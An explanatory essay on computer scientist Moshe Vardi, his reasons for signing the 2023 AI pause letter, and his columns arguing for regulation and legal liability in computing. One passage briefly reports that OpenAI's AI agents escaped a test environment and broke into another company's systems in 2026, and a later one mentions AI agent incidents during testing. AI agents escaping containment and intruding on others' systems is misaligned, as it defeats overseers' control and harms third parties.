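# Moshe Vardi's signature of the 2023 AI pause letter and his case for regulating computing

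## Who is Moshe Vardi, and what did the pause letter ask for?

Moshe Y. Vardi is an Israeli computer scientist at Rice University in Houston, Texas, who works on mathematical logic and its uses in computing. For a decade he edited *Communications of the ACM* (*Communications*), the monthly magazine of a large professional society. In 2023 he signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments", usually called the pause letter. In it, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Vardi told interviewers soon afterwards that he had signed despite disagreeing with nearly all of the wording. Since 2019 he has published columns arguing that computing needs regulation and legal liability, and that the people who work in it have duties to the public.

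### Logic, verification and a magazine

Vardi joined Rice in 1993 (Rice News, *Moshe Vardi wins ACM Presidential Award*, 2017) and has written or co-written more than 800 papers (IEEE Computer Society, *Moshe Y. Vardi*). Much of this work concerns verification, which means checking mathematically that hardware or software meets its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try, verification shows that a property holds in every case the mathematical model of the system allows.

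In a 1986 paper with Pierre Wolper, Vardi gave a method for automatically checking whether a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification is that every request eventually gets an answer. The verifier builds an automaton (a simple abstract machine) that accepts exactly the runs in which some request waits forever. It then looks for a run that the system can produce and the automaton accepts. Any such run is a concrete example of the fault. If there is none, the system meets the specification. In symbols, a system M satisfies a property φ exactly when L(M) ∩ L(A¬φ) = ∅, where L(M) is the set of runs that M can produce and L(A¬φ) is the set of runs that break φ.

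Vardi told the IEEE Computer Society in *Finding the Beauty in Computer Science and Engineering* (2025) that a conference rejected the paper in 1985 because it looked too simple. He and Wolper added a complicated section, which he said nobody looks at today, and another conference accepted the paper. Vardi later spent years consulting for the chipmaker Intel, where he and its engineers turned the academic logic into a specification language that became the basis of an industry standard.

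This work belongs to automated reasoning, a branch of AI far removed from the training of large language models. Vardi came to the 2023 debate as a specialist in proving that systems meet written specifications, which nobody knew how to do for a chatbot. He had also long been interested in technology and society. He teaches research ethics as well as logic and leads Rice's Initiative on Technology, Culture and Society, as Ferreyra reported in *Moshe Vardi earns top computer science honor*.

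Most computing professionals who know Vardi's opinions know them from *Communications of the ACM*. Its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 103,009 members in its 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States, according to *New role*, Crick's (2026) post about becoming the society's secretary/treasurer. The magazine reports a monthly readership of over 100,000 ACM members, which is so close to the total membership that it probably counts everyone who receives the magazine, not just those who open it.

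The magazine had a narrower following when Vardi took on its revival in January 2007. In the 1970s it had published the founding papers on relational databases and on RSA encryption. By the 1990s it had drifted towards management information systems, and many members had stopped caring about it. In *Ten Years at the Helm of Communications of the ACM*, Vardi explains that authors submit work resembling what a publication already prints, so the drift reinforced itself without anyone choosing it. Instead of relying on submissions, he had an editorial board of about 100 volunteers look for topics and authors across all of computing. The new version appeared in July 2008.

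Vardi stepped down as editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM on 30 June 2017 and stayed on the editorial board as senior editor. He still writes for the magazine, and its July 2026 issue includes a column under his standing title, "Vardi's Insights" (Communications of the ACM, 2026). The magazine's readers include database engineers, chip designers, theorists and teachers, so a column there reaches a wider range of people than a paper in a specialist journal would. ACM (2024) made the whole magazine free online in March 2024, so people outside the society can read it too. The magazine publishes the columns as opinion, separately from its peer-reviewed articles.

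### What FLI asked the labs to stop

FLI dated the pause letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting the heads of several AI-focused organisations and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). FLI does not name Vardi among the people it consulted.

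In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) begins its case for a pause by describing a race among AI labs to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. It then asks four questions: whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. The first two concern harms that many people already expected in 2023, while the last two concern existential risk, the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently and severely harmed. FLI then says that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, and readers can agree with that whichever of the four questions worries them.

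Putting these worries side by side annoyed some of the researchers FLI had cited. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the first paper in FLI's references, objected that the danger had always been the concentration of power in the hands of people, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature, rather than AI that is too powerful. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the letter to feed hype and benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. Kahn (2023) reported both reactions in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on 29 March, the day the letter made news.

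FLI asked labs only to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Companies could keep selling and improving their existing systems, and other AI research could continue. FLI expected the pause to affect only a few developers.

The letter did not define "more powerful", as Kahn pointed out. FLI replied on 31 March that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This is workable in principle, since computation can be measured. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so a rival lab could not have been sure whether its next model would exceed the threshold.

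The pause was to last at least six months. In that time, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI's footnote supports this very demanding standard with an international principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which is much easier to meet. The letter also gives no test for when training may resume, beyond a general statement that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Anyone who took that statement literally would have expected the pause to last beyond autumn 2023.

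FLI said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. These conditions matter because a lab that stops alone loses ground to the labs that carry on, so even a lab that would like to stop has a reason not to. If every lab commits in public and can check on the others, that reason goes away. FLI did not explain how the checking would work, which is a serious gap, because a nervous competitor has little reason to trust the commitment without it.

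The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly. FLI did not specify which governments should act or under what legal powers. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, opposed the pause because he thought government intervention was the only realistic way to achieve it. He wrote that governments harm competition and innovation when they halt technologies they do not understand.

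### The measures that came with the pause

Near its end the letter has a second set of requests. FLI wanted AI developers to work with policymakers, "in parallel" with the pause, on a system of AI governance with at least these parts:

- regulatory authorities whose whole job is AI;
- oversight of highly capable AI systems, and tracking of the large stocks of computing power needed to build them;
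- watermarks and other provenance tools, which help people tell real material from synthetic and trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability, meaning a legal duty to pay, for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical research on AI safety;
- well-funded institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

Unlike the pause, which was temporary and which a few companies could have carried out on their own, the governance measures are permanent, and most of them need legislation or public money. They apply to AI in ordinary use as well as to the next giant training run. FLI conceded that the measures would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would help build the political will for them.

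The pause and regulation do not depend on each other. A legislature can make companies liable for harm from their products without halting any training, and a lab can stop training for six months without any change in the law. Someone who thinks the talk of replacement by nonhuman minds is fanciful may still want a regulator, an audit and a right to sue. People could only sign the letter as a whole, so a signature does not show which part the signatory wanted. FLI said that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent".

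### How many people signed, and what followed

The signature counts vary widely, mostly because people kept signing. Kahn reported more than 1,100 names on 29 March 2023. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 by Friday, 31 March. A year later the total was more than 30,000, and in August 2026 FLI's page showed 31,810.

Some figures do not fit this sequence. FLI's FAQ, dated 31 March 2023, mentions over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which is more than Reuters' total for the same day. FLI kept updating that page, so the numbers may well be later than the date. At least one account from 2023 gives more than 50,000 signatures, far more than FLI displays now. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure counts submissions, while FLI's counts only confirmed names. The letter got onto social media before FLI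 was ready, pranksters added people who had never signed, and FLI then tightened its checks. The 31,810 on FLI's page is the safest figure to use.

No leading lab paused in response. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, FLI's review of the first year, wrote that the companies had if anything sped up, and no government imposed a moratorium. The governance measures made somewhat more progress. Aguirre cited a US executive order on sharing safety test results with the government, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. He found almost no progress on liability.

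OpenAI did pause parts of its work on new frontier models in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But this was one company reacting to its own accident, whereas FLI had asked for a joint and verifiable halt before any accident happened.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies took up part of the same subject in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A day later there were more than 1,200, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI,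 said the company had helped shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Unlike the pause letter, their request did not call on any company to slow down now. They were particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can follow. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

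Both documents are based on the premise that a lab that slowed down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage. In 2023 FLI asked for a verifiable pause but did not say how to verify it. Three years later the people who build the systems were asking a government to help develop a way to do so.

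## Why did Vardi sign a letter he mostly disagreed with?

Vardi signed because he wanted people in the technology industry to say publicly that the free market should not decide what happens with AI. He saw the pause letter as the first statement in which many of them did so. Its wording mattered much less to him. He explained this to Isabella Struckman, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on 28 April 2023, five weeks after the date on the letter.

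### The interviews

In *Why They're Worried*, a study written for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed and what worried them about AI. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 in conversation and the rest through a questionnaire.

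The study is also good evidence that Vardi signed the letter. Struckman and Kupiec present him as a signatory and quote him on his decision, and they say that every interviewee read and approved how they were represented. They note when an interviewee they quote had not signed, as with Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft executive.

Vardi has no post at MIT, so he was probably among the first hundred signatories. FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the letter. If Vardi was one of them, he signed before the letter had any publicity.

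Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed contributed, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to reply than those who were happy with the letter. So we can't infer from the study what share of the 30,000-odd signatories had doubts. That matters less for Vardi's own reasons, since he approved the quotations, but they are short, and Struckman and Kupiec do not report which lines he objected to. He also gave his reasons after a month of public argument, when he already knew how much attention the letter had attracted, so they may reflect some hindsight.

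### What he saw in the letter

Vardi told Struckman that he "disagreed with almost every line", but he valued that many tech leaders, including some from industry, were saying that "AI is too important to leave it to the free market".

The letter does not mention the free market. It comes closest in the sentence about "unelected tech leaders" and in the list of governance measures, which includes regulators, audits and liability. Vardi's reading is still fair, because there would be little need for most of those measures if competition between companies could be relied on to produce safe AI.

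His claim that it was the first such statement is weaker, although it roughly holds. The Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI in the letter as accepting that "at some point" independent review before training might be important, and that the most advanced labs might agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. OpenAI had therefore already conceded part of the argument, but it was talking about some later date, whereas the signatories said the time had come.

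Vardi took no position on existential risk. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told Struckman, adding that he was not saying whether it was coming. He wanted people to deal with "the clear and present danger" first. Some of his disagreement was presumably with the letter's passages about nonhuman minds and losing control of civilisation. His objection to its questions about propaganda and jobs is harder to explain, because he was worried about both. Either he exaggerated in saying he disagreed with "almost every line", or he disliked how FLI worded those questions.

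### The dangers he named

Vardi thought AI "already runs the world in many ways", and his first worry was older than chatbots. Social media and video sites use algorithms to choose what each person sees, and according to Vardi these choose "information that will maximize profit". Because the sites earn money from attention, the most profitable item is often the one that keeps a particular person looking, so two neighbours can end up with quite different news. "We now see different realities," he said, and he thought people were drifting apart economically as well as in their beliefs.

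Vardi's remarks to Struckman do not establish how much of this division comes from algorithms and how much from politics or television. Struckman and Kupiec also worried that systems that already recommend misleading material could soon have much more of it to recommend, because other systems would be writing it.

He also expected phishing to get worse. Phishers send emails posing as a bank, an employer or a friend to get passwords or money. People often spot these emails because they are clumsily worded or obviously mass-produced, and a language model can easily fix both problems. Vardi asked what share of people knew how to look for phishing even then, and how quickly that share would fall as the emails improved. With GPT-4 already open to paying customers, he thought "that horse has already left the stable".

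Vardi was also worried about jobs. He said it was easy to ignore the part of the working class that automation had already left without work. He was extremely concerned that the new systems were ready to take on creative tasks and move into white-collar work.

A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have done very little about any of this. The algorithms that choose what people see did not depend on such systems. Phishers could have kept using GPT-4, which FLI did not ask OpenAI to withdraw. Employers could have kept automating with existing models, though they might have waited six months longer for better ones. The measures relevant to Vardi's worries are the permanent ones in the letter's governance list.

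The three dangers explain why he wanted governments to act on AI, but they do not give him much reason to want a pause. He may also have had other concerns, since he raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, and nobody proposes such controls for phishing.

### The other signatories

Few of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had signed hoping for a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe anyone who signed expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he could see from the main signatories that the letter might have a public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

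Some did like the idea of a pause. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". He also thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious, which is a reason to sign even if no pause follows. A manager who wants to delay a release can point to a thousand experts asking for delay. James Koppel, a software researcher, went much further than the letter, arguing that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind.

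Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, judged the letter the way people probably judge most petitions. He weighed it up and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Vardi disagreed with almost every line, so he can't have signed on that basis. He must have given nearly all the weight to one message and to the people sending it.

The whole group could accept that message. In their summary for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that many interviewees "neither anticipated nor advocated for a pause", but that all thought rapidly developing and deploying advanced AI was inappropriate and potentially very dangerous. None believed AI should be left entirely to the free market. Vardi's reason for signing was therefore less unusual than his opinion of the text.

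### Did the signatures mislead the public?

An obvious objection is that many of these professors signed a doomsday message they did not believe. Most people who saw the news about the letter did not study the governance measures near its end. They learned that many experts had signed a warning about AI and assumed that the experts believed it. Struckman and Kupiec say that the expert signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous, and that most of the experts were then counted simply as supporters. If many of them privately thought the apocalyptic passages were wrong, the public misunderstood what experts believed.

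Another objection should trouble Vardi more because it comes from someone with similar priorities. Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI affects society. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, she said the letter missed the dominance of companies like Google and Microsoft, the threat to creative workers and exaggerated claims about products. She said a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". If she was right, Vardi was helping to distract people from the dangers he most wanted addressed.

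Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, made a more fundamental criticism in PopSci's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Torres blamed supporters of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Torres said they had promoted human-level AI as humanity's saviour, billionaires had believed them, companies had started to build it, and now the same people were alarmed at how fast the work was going. On this view, a letter about the enormous power of future AI adds to the excitement that drives the race. That may be true, but the same objection would apply to almost any public warning about powerful AI, even a correct one.

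The signatories replied that the letter worked. Perilli called it "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted", from regulators as well as the press. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with the public attention to risks and proposed regulation even if the moratorium failed. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, did not think a thousand signatures alone would make a difference, but he thought regulators would, so he signed to draw attention to AI's risks.

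The letter certainly got attention, but it is less clear how much it added. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were attracting plenty on their own, and Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who signed, already thought the US government was moving quickly. Myers West's view also has some support, since a year later FLI itself found almost no progress on liability, one of the measures on its list that dealt with present concerns.

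But even complete success would not show that the signatures were honest, because they may have given people a false belief about what experts thought, and a false belief can have good effects. A better defence for Vardi is that he declined to say whether the doomsday message was true, rather than rejecting it. Still, readers would have assumed something different from his name on the letter, and attaching a public note of his own would have been more candid. However, he could hardly have got what he wanted alone. He could argue in his column that AI should not be left to the market, but a professor's column does not show that people in industry agree.

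### Why Demis Hassabis refused

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also thought the pause would not work, and he refused to sign. He argued that only the companies that signed would stop, which would be no use because the whole world, including China, would have to stop. He also could not see who would monitor the pause.

He also thought a pause might make things worse. If all AI development stopped for ten years, chips and data centres would keep improving. By the end, a talented programmer at home might have as much computing power as a whole data centre had at the start. The race to develop AI could then be far more frantic and among strangers, whereas in 2023 only a few companies were in the lead and their heads all knew each other.

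This is a reasonable argument against a ten-year moratorium, but FLI had asked for at least six months, and home computers would not become as powerful as data centres in that time. The objection about who would take part and who would check compliance is much stronger, because FLI had no good answer to it. Hassabis also ran one of the few labs that would have had to stop, which gave him a stake that Vardi did not have.

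Hassabis and most of the signatories in the study expected the same outcome, so their forecasts do not explain why they acted differently. Hassabis treated a signature as agreement to a proposal, and he thought the proposal was bad. Vardi saw it as a way to add to a public message. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, applied an even stricter standard than Hassabis and refused to sign because he thought FLI was asking for far too little.

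Two months later Hassabis was more flexible. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis would have liked another sentence about the benefits of AI, but he signed because he thought it important for credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. Vardi signed the pause letter for a similar reason.

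Sam Altman, who had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", signed the one-sentence statement too. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the statement, at 22 words, hardly had room for more nuance. It also contained very little to object to, since it did not ask any company to do anything.

### What else Vardi has signed

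Vardi also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The list of signatories has no dates, but even if he signed on the first day, he had already told Struckman that doomsday was not upon us. At least five other contributors to the MIT study signed it too: Isola, Rosman, Andrew Barto, Steve Petersen and Alessandro Saffiotti.

This weakens the idea that the professors had just been careless with a long letter. The one-sentence statement is only about extinction risk, so nobody could have signed it for its less dramatic parts. A person can consistently want extinction risk to be a priority without knowing whether extinction is likely, just as governments prepare for pandemics that may not come. Making it a priority is harder to reconcile with Vardi's wish to deal with present dangers first. He may have become more worried, or thought there was room for both.

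His connection with the Future of Life Institute was also older than the pause letter. In January 2015 he signed its open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as editor-in-chief of *Communications*. That July, AI and robotics researchers published another open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Vardi's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons* introduced a debate about it in *Communications* between Stephen Goose and Ronald Arkin.

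FLI also gave Vardi money. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists a recommended grant of $69,000 in 2015 for his project "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work". The program was funded by Elon Musk, later the best-known signatory of the pause letter, and the Open Philanthropy Project. Vardi proposed to spend the grant on a one-day summit in Washington, where policymakers could attend. In his project summary, which appears in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi*, he promised an informed discussion in place of the media's "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts", a description many people would also have applied to the pause letter.

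This grant probably helps to explain how FLI knew Vardi, but it would be a poor explanation for his signature. It was small and paid for a conference about jobs rather than superintelligence. He signed the letter more than seven years later, and was quick to criticise it.

The grant does show that his worry about work predates ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, Davey (2017) interviewed him for FLI before the summit. Vardi said then that one in five working-class American men aged 25 to 54 without a college education was not working. He also worried about the power of large technology companies. A company with more users collects more data, which its machine-learning systems use to improve the product. The better product attracts more users, so smaller rivals struggle to catch up.

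He thought such companies employed few people for their size. In 1990 the three largest companies in Detroit were worth $65 billion and had 1.2 million workers, while in 2016 the three largest in Silicon Valley were worth $1.5 trillion and had 190,000. That is roughly $54,000 of company value per worker in Detroit and $7.9 million in Silicon Valley, without adjusting for inflation. The comparison leaves out jobs that technology companies create elsewhere, but Vardi found it striking in 2017, which probably helps explain why he would welcome a public statement against leaving AI to the market.

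Vardi later endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) as an individual. FLI also endorsed the declaration and lists it among its open letters. Its 33 principles cover matters including child protection, monopolies and legal liability for AI developers. Other endorsers include people with very different politics, such as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Ralph Nader. The Project Liberty Institute attached a note to its endorsement saying that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work, but Vardi's endorsement has no such note.

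One of the principles would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports it. This repeats almost word for word the demand in a statement FLI published in autumn 2025. Stuart Russell, quoted in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, said the 2025 statement was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, only a "proposal to require adequate safety measures". Even on that reading, the prohibition goes well beyond the six-month pause FLI asked for in 2023, because it has no end date.

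## Why does Vardi want law, and not only ethics, to govern computing?

Vardi expects companies to do whatever is profitable and legal. When this harms society, he thinks the practical remedy is to change what is legal, or who pays for the damage, because companies rarely put conscience ahead of profit. He made this case in two columns for *Communications*, on personal data in January 2019 and on insecure software in November 2022. Both predate the pause letter and help explain what he meant in 2023 by not leaving AI to the free market.

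### Safer cars without better drivers

Vardi wrote *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* (2019) in response to a bad year for the technology industry. In 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected data from millions of Facebook profiles without the users' consent and used it for political purposes. The *Boston Globe* called this an ethics crisis in computer science, and universities hurried to launch ethics courses. Vardi doubted that the problem was an ethics crisis and that ethics courses would solve it.

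Vardi compared computing with the car. The Ford Model T went into production in 1908, and crashes now kill more than a million people a year. Yet the fatality rate has been falling for over a century. He attributed the decline to safer cars, safer roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws, not to ethics training for drivers.

He then turned to the internet companies, which earn most of their money from targeted advertising and need personal data for it. The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff calls this surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit by collecting data on people and using it to predict or steer their behaviour. Vardi thought this business model led directly to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. He did not expect companies to give up something so lucrative for ethical reasons, and he thought it unreasonable to ask them to. To him, the problem was that surveillance capitalism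 is "completely legal in many countries".

Ethics still has a place in this argument, as a reason for making laws. People find trade in human organs repugnant, so governments ban it, and the ban binds even those who see nothing wrong with the trade.

The car comparison is good evidence that a dangerous technology can become much safer without any improvement in human character. It is a weaker guide to what to do about data, because people disagree about whether a targeted advertisement harms anyone, whereas everyone agrees that a fatal crash is bad and the police can count the dead. Vardi also did not separate the effect of regulation from other causes, such as better emergency medicine. Regulation was also slow to arrive, since the US Congress did not give the federal government power to set safety standards for cars until 1966, 58 years after the first Model T.

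The argument about companies also has a gap. Vardi wrote that the industry had successfully lobbied against regulation for decades. If so, the companies helped keep surveillance legal, which makes its legality a poor excuse for them. He revised the column's position in 2025.

### Who pays when software fails?

Vardi applied similar reasoning to security in the November 2022 column, "Accountability and Liability in Computing". He had written in 2017 that, 70 years into the computer age, we still did not seem to know how to build secure information systems. In 2022 he would have changed only the number of years in that statement. In May 2021, the operator of the Colonial oil pipeline in the United States had to halt it because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable a victim's computers and demand payment.

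CRA's *Senior Editor of Communications of the ACM, Moshe Vardi, Shares Concern* (2022) reported that Vardi thought the main obstacle might be economic and that he had just attended a workshop on incentives for hardware security. Security costs money and often makes a product slower. Buyers can see the speed and the price but usually can't judge the security, so a company that skimps on it may sell more. This is a market failure, where free exchange leaves society worse off than it could be. The cause is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from the price.

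His main example was the licence that people must click through before using a program. It usually says that the company will not pay for any damage, even personal injury, unless the law forbids such a clause. Vardi complained that the law rarely forbids it, so software companies escape strict liability, a maker's legal duty to pay for harm its product causes even if the maker was not careless. Under strict liability, someone injured by an exploding kettle generally has to show that the kettle was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

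A person who accepts a licence is part of the transaction, so "externality" only loosely describes their losses. The word does fit the losses of a motorist who can't buy petrol because hackers have shut down a pipeline.

Vardi took the link between liability and accountability from a 1996 paper by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned that computers were eroding accountability. She described four barriers to it, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), with Nissenbaum as a co-author, later revisited:

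- "many hands": so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is to blame;
- "bugs": developers treat errors as unavoidable, and so as nobody's fault;
- the computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as if it could be morally responsible;
- "ownership without liability": companies own the software but do not have to answer for the harm it does.

Vardi's main argument was that vendors are responsible for the safety of their products, but nobody holds them to that responsibility unless they are legally liable.

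Making companies liable would leave the other barriers largely in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes liability, which is mostly about who must compensate whom, from the accountability that interested Nissenbaum, which means having to answer for what one did. An insured company could settle every claim without ever explaining what went wrong, although a company that expects to pay does have a reason to find out.

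The software industry usually defends its liability waivers by saying that users agreed to them. Vardi called this a red herring, because a user can't negotiate with a software company. Lawyers call such take-it-or-leave-it agreements adhesion contracts, and courts have long struck out especially unfair terms in them. Vardi accepted that the waivers may have been reasonable when all computing was experimental. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, makers of physical goods used similar disclaimers until courts threw them out in the twentieth century, but software disclaimers survived. Vardi did not know why the courts had let them stand, and he wanted legislators to step in.

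### A worked example

The numbers in this example are not Vardi's. Suppose a flaw in a firm's software has a 5% chance of causing its users a $100 million loss, and a $2 million fix would cut that chance to 1%. The fix would lower the expected harm (the probability multiplied by the loss) from $5 million to $1 million. It would spare society $4 million in expected harm and cost $2 million, so the firm should make it.

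| Legal rule | Firm's expected cost without the fix | Firm's expected cost with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $3 million |
| Negligence, with a perfectly informed court | $5 million | $2 million |

A firm that owes nothing has no financial reason to pay for the fix, unless it fears losing customers. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $5 million without the fix and $3 million with it, including $2 million for the fix and $1 million for the remaining risk.

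Negligence, under which a firm pays only if it was careless, gives the same incentive in theory, because a court that knew these numbers would call it careless to skip the fix. But the users would have to prove that the fix existed and was worth the money, and the firm has most of that information. Strict liability spares them from having to prove this, and it also compensates them if the firm makes the fix and the loss happens anyway.

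The incentive works only if the firm expects to pay for enough of the harm. The fix costs $2 million and reduces expected harm by $4 million, so it is worthwhile for the firm only if the firm expects to pay for more than half of the harm. If users recover only 40% of their losses, the fix saves the firm $1.6 million, which is less than it costs. Bankruptcy causes a similar problem. For a firm with only $20 million to lose, the fix cuts expected payments from $1 million to $200,000, and that $800,000 saving is also less than the cost.

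### What the EU has changed

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is the closest current law to what Vardi asked for. Under the directive, software is a product, and companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. The recitals, which explain how to read the directive, extend this to software that people use over the internet and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A clause like the one Vardi attacked will therefore not protect a company against claims under the directive.

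The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. Member states still have until 9 December to write the rules into national law, which is why both dates are in use.

Many countries will probably be late in putting the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve countries had drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. The delay matters because people generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone.

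The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) pointed out that it also doesn't cover money that an AI agent simply loses.

So it would not have helped much with either of Vardi's examples, even if they had happened in Europe under the new rules. Cambridge Analytica took people's data but did not destroy it, and taking data is a matter for data-protection law. The pipeline operator was a company, and only individuals can claim.

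The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue when someone's fault caused harm through AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

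One gap they were arguing about is liability for harm during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) connected the renewed debate to incidents with AI agents, some of which happened before commercial release. The Product Liability Directive may not cover harm that a system causes during a company's own tests, since a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

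### Would liability do more harm than good?

Vardi concedes the most common objection to regulation. "Of course regulation chills innovation," he wrote in 2019, adding that the whole point is to chill the kinds of innovation that public policy wants to chill. He thought regulation could also encourage innovation, as it had with car safety and fuel efficiency.

He put it more gently in 2023, when he told Struckman and Kupiec that regulation "does not stifle innovation necessarily". If it focuses on safety, he said, "it induces trust and helps the market". This is plausible for products that buyers can't inspect. People board aeroplanes without checking the engines, for example, because they trust that someone else was required to check them.

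But it is harder to discourage only the innovations that should be discouraged, and Vardi admitted that careless regulation can have unpredictable effects. He referred readers to a debate in the magazine's December 2018 issue. In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, Etzioni (2018) proposed regulating applications of AI but not research. He also wanted the owner, operator or builder of an AI system to be responsible for what it does, so that "the AI did it" would be no excuse.

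Liability has an advantage over detailed rules here, because the firm can work out which fix is best and legislators don't have to. But liability can still discourage useful products, since a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes does not collect all the benefit its products create.

Januschewsky, who builds software tools and is about to test an app with outside users, thinks the new liability rules matter more than the EU's AI Act to small software businesses. Small firms have more reason to worry because a one-person business may not survive a lawsuit, while a large company can spread the cost over millions of customers. Under the directive, a small firm that supplies a software component can agree with the manufacturer using it that the manufacturer will not recover its losses from the small firm, but this does not protect the small firm from claims by the injured person.

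The directive exempts free and open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, when volunteers or others develop or supply it outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the software. This seems right, because the company earns money from the product and can test the code before using it.

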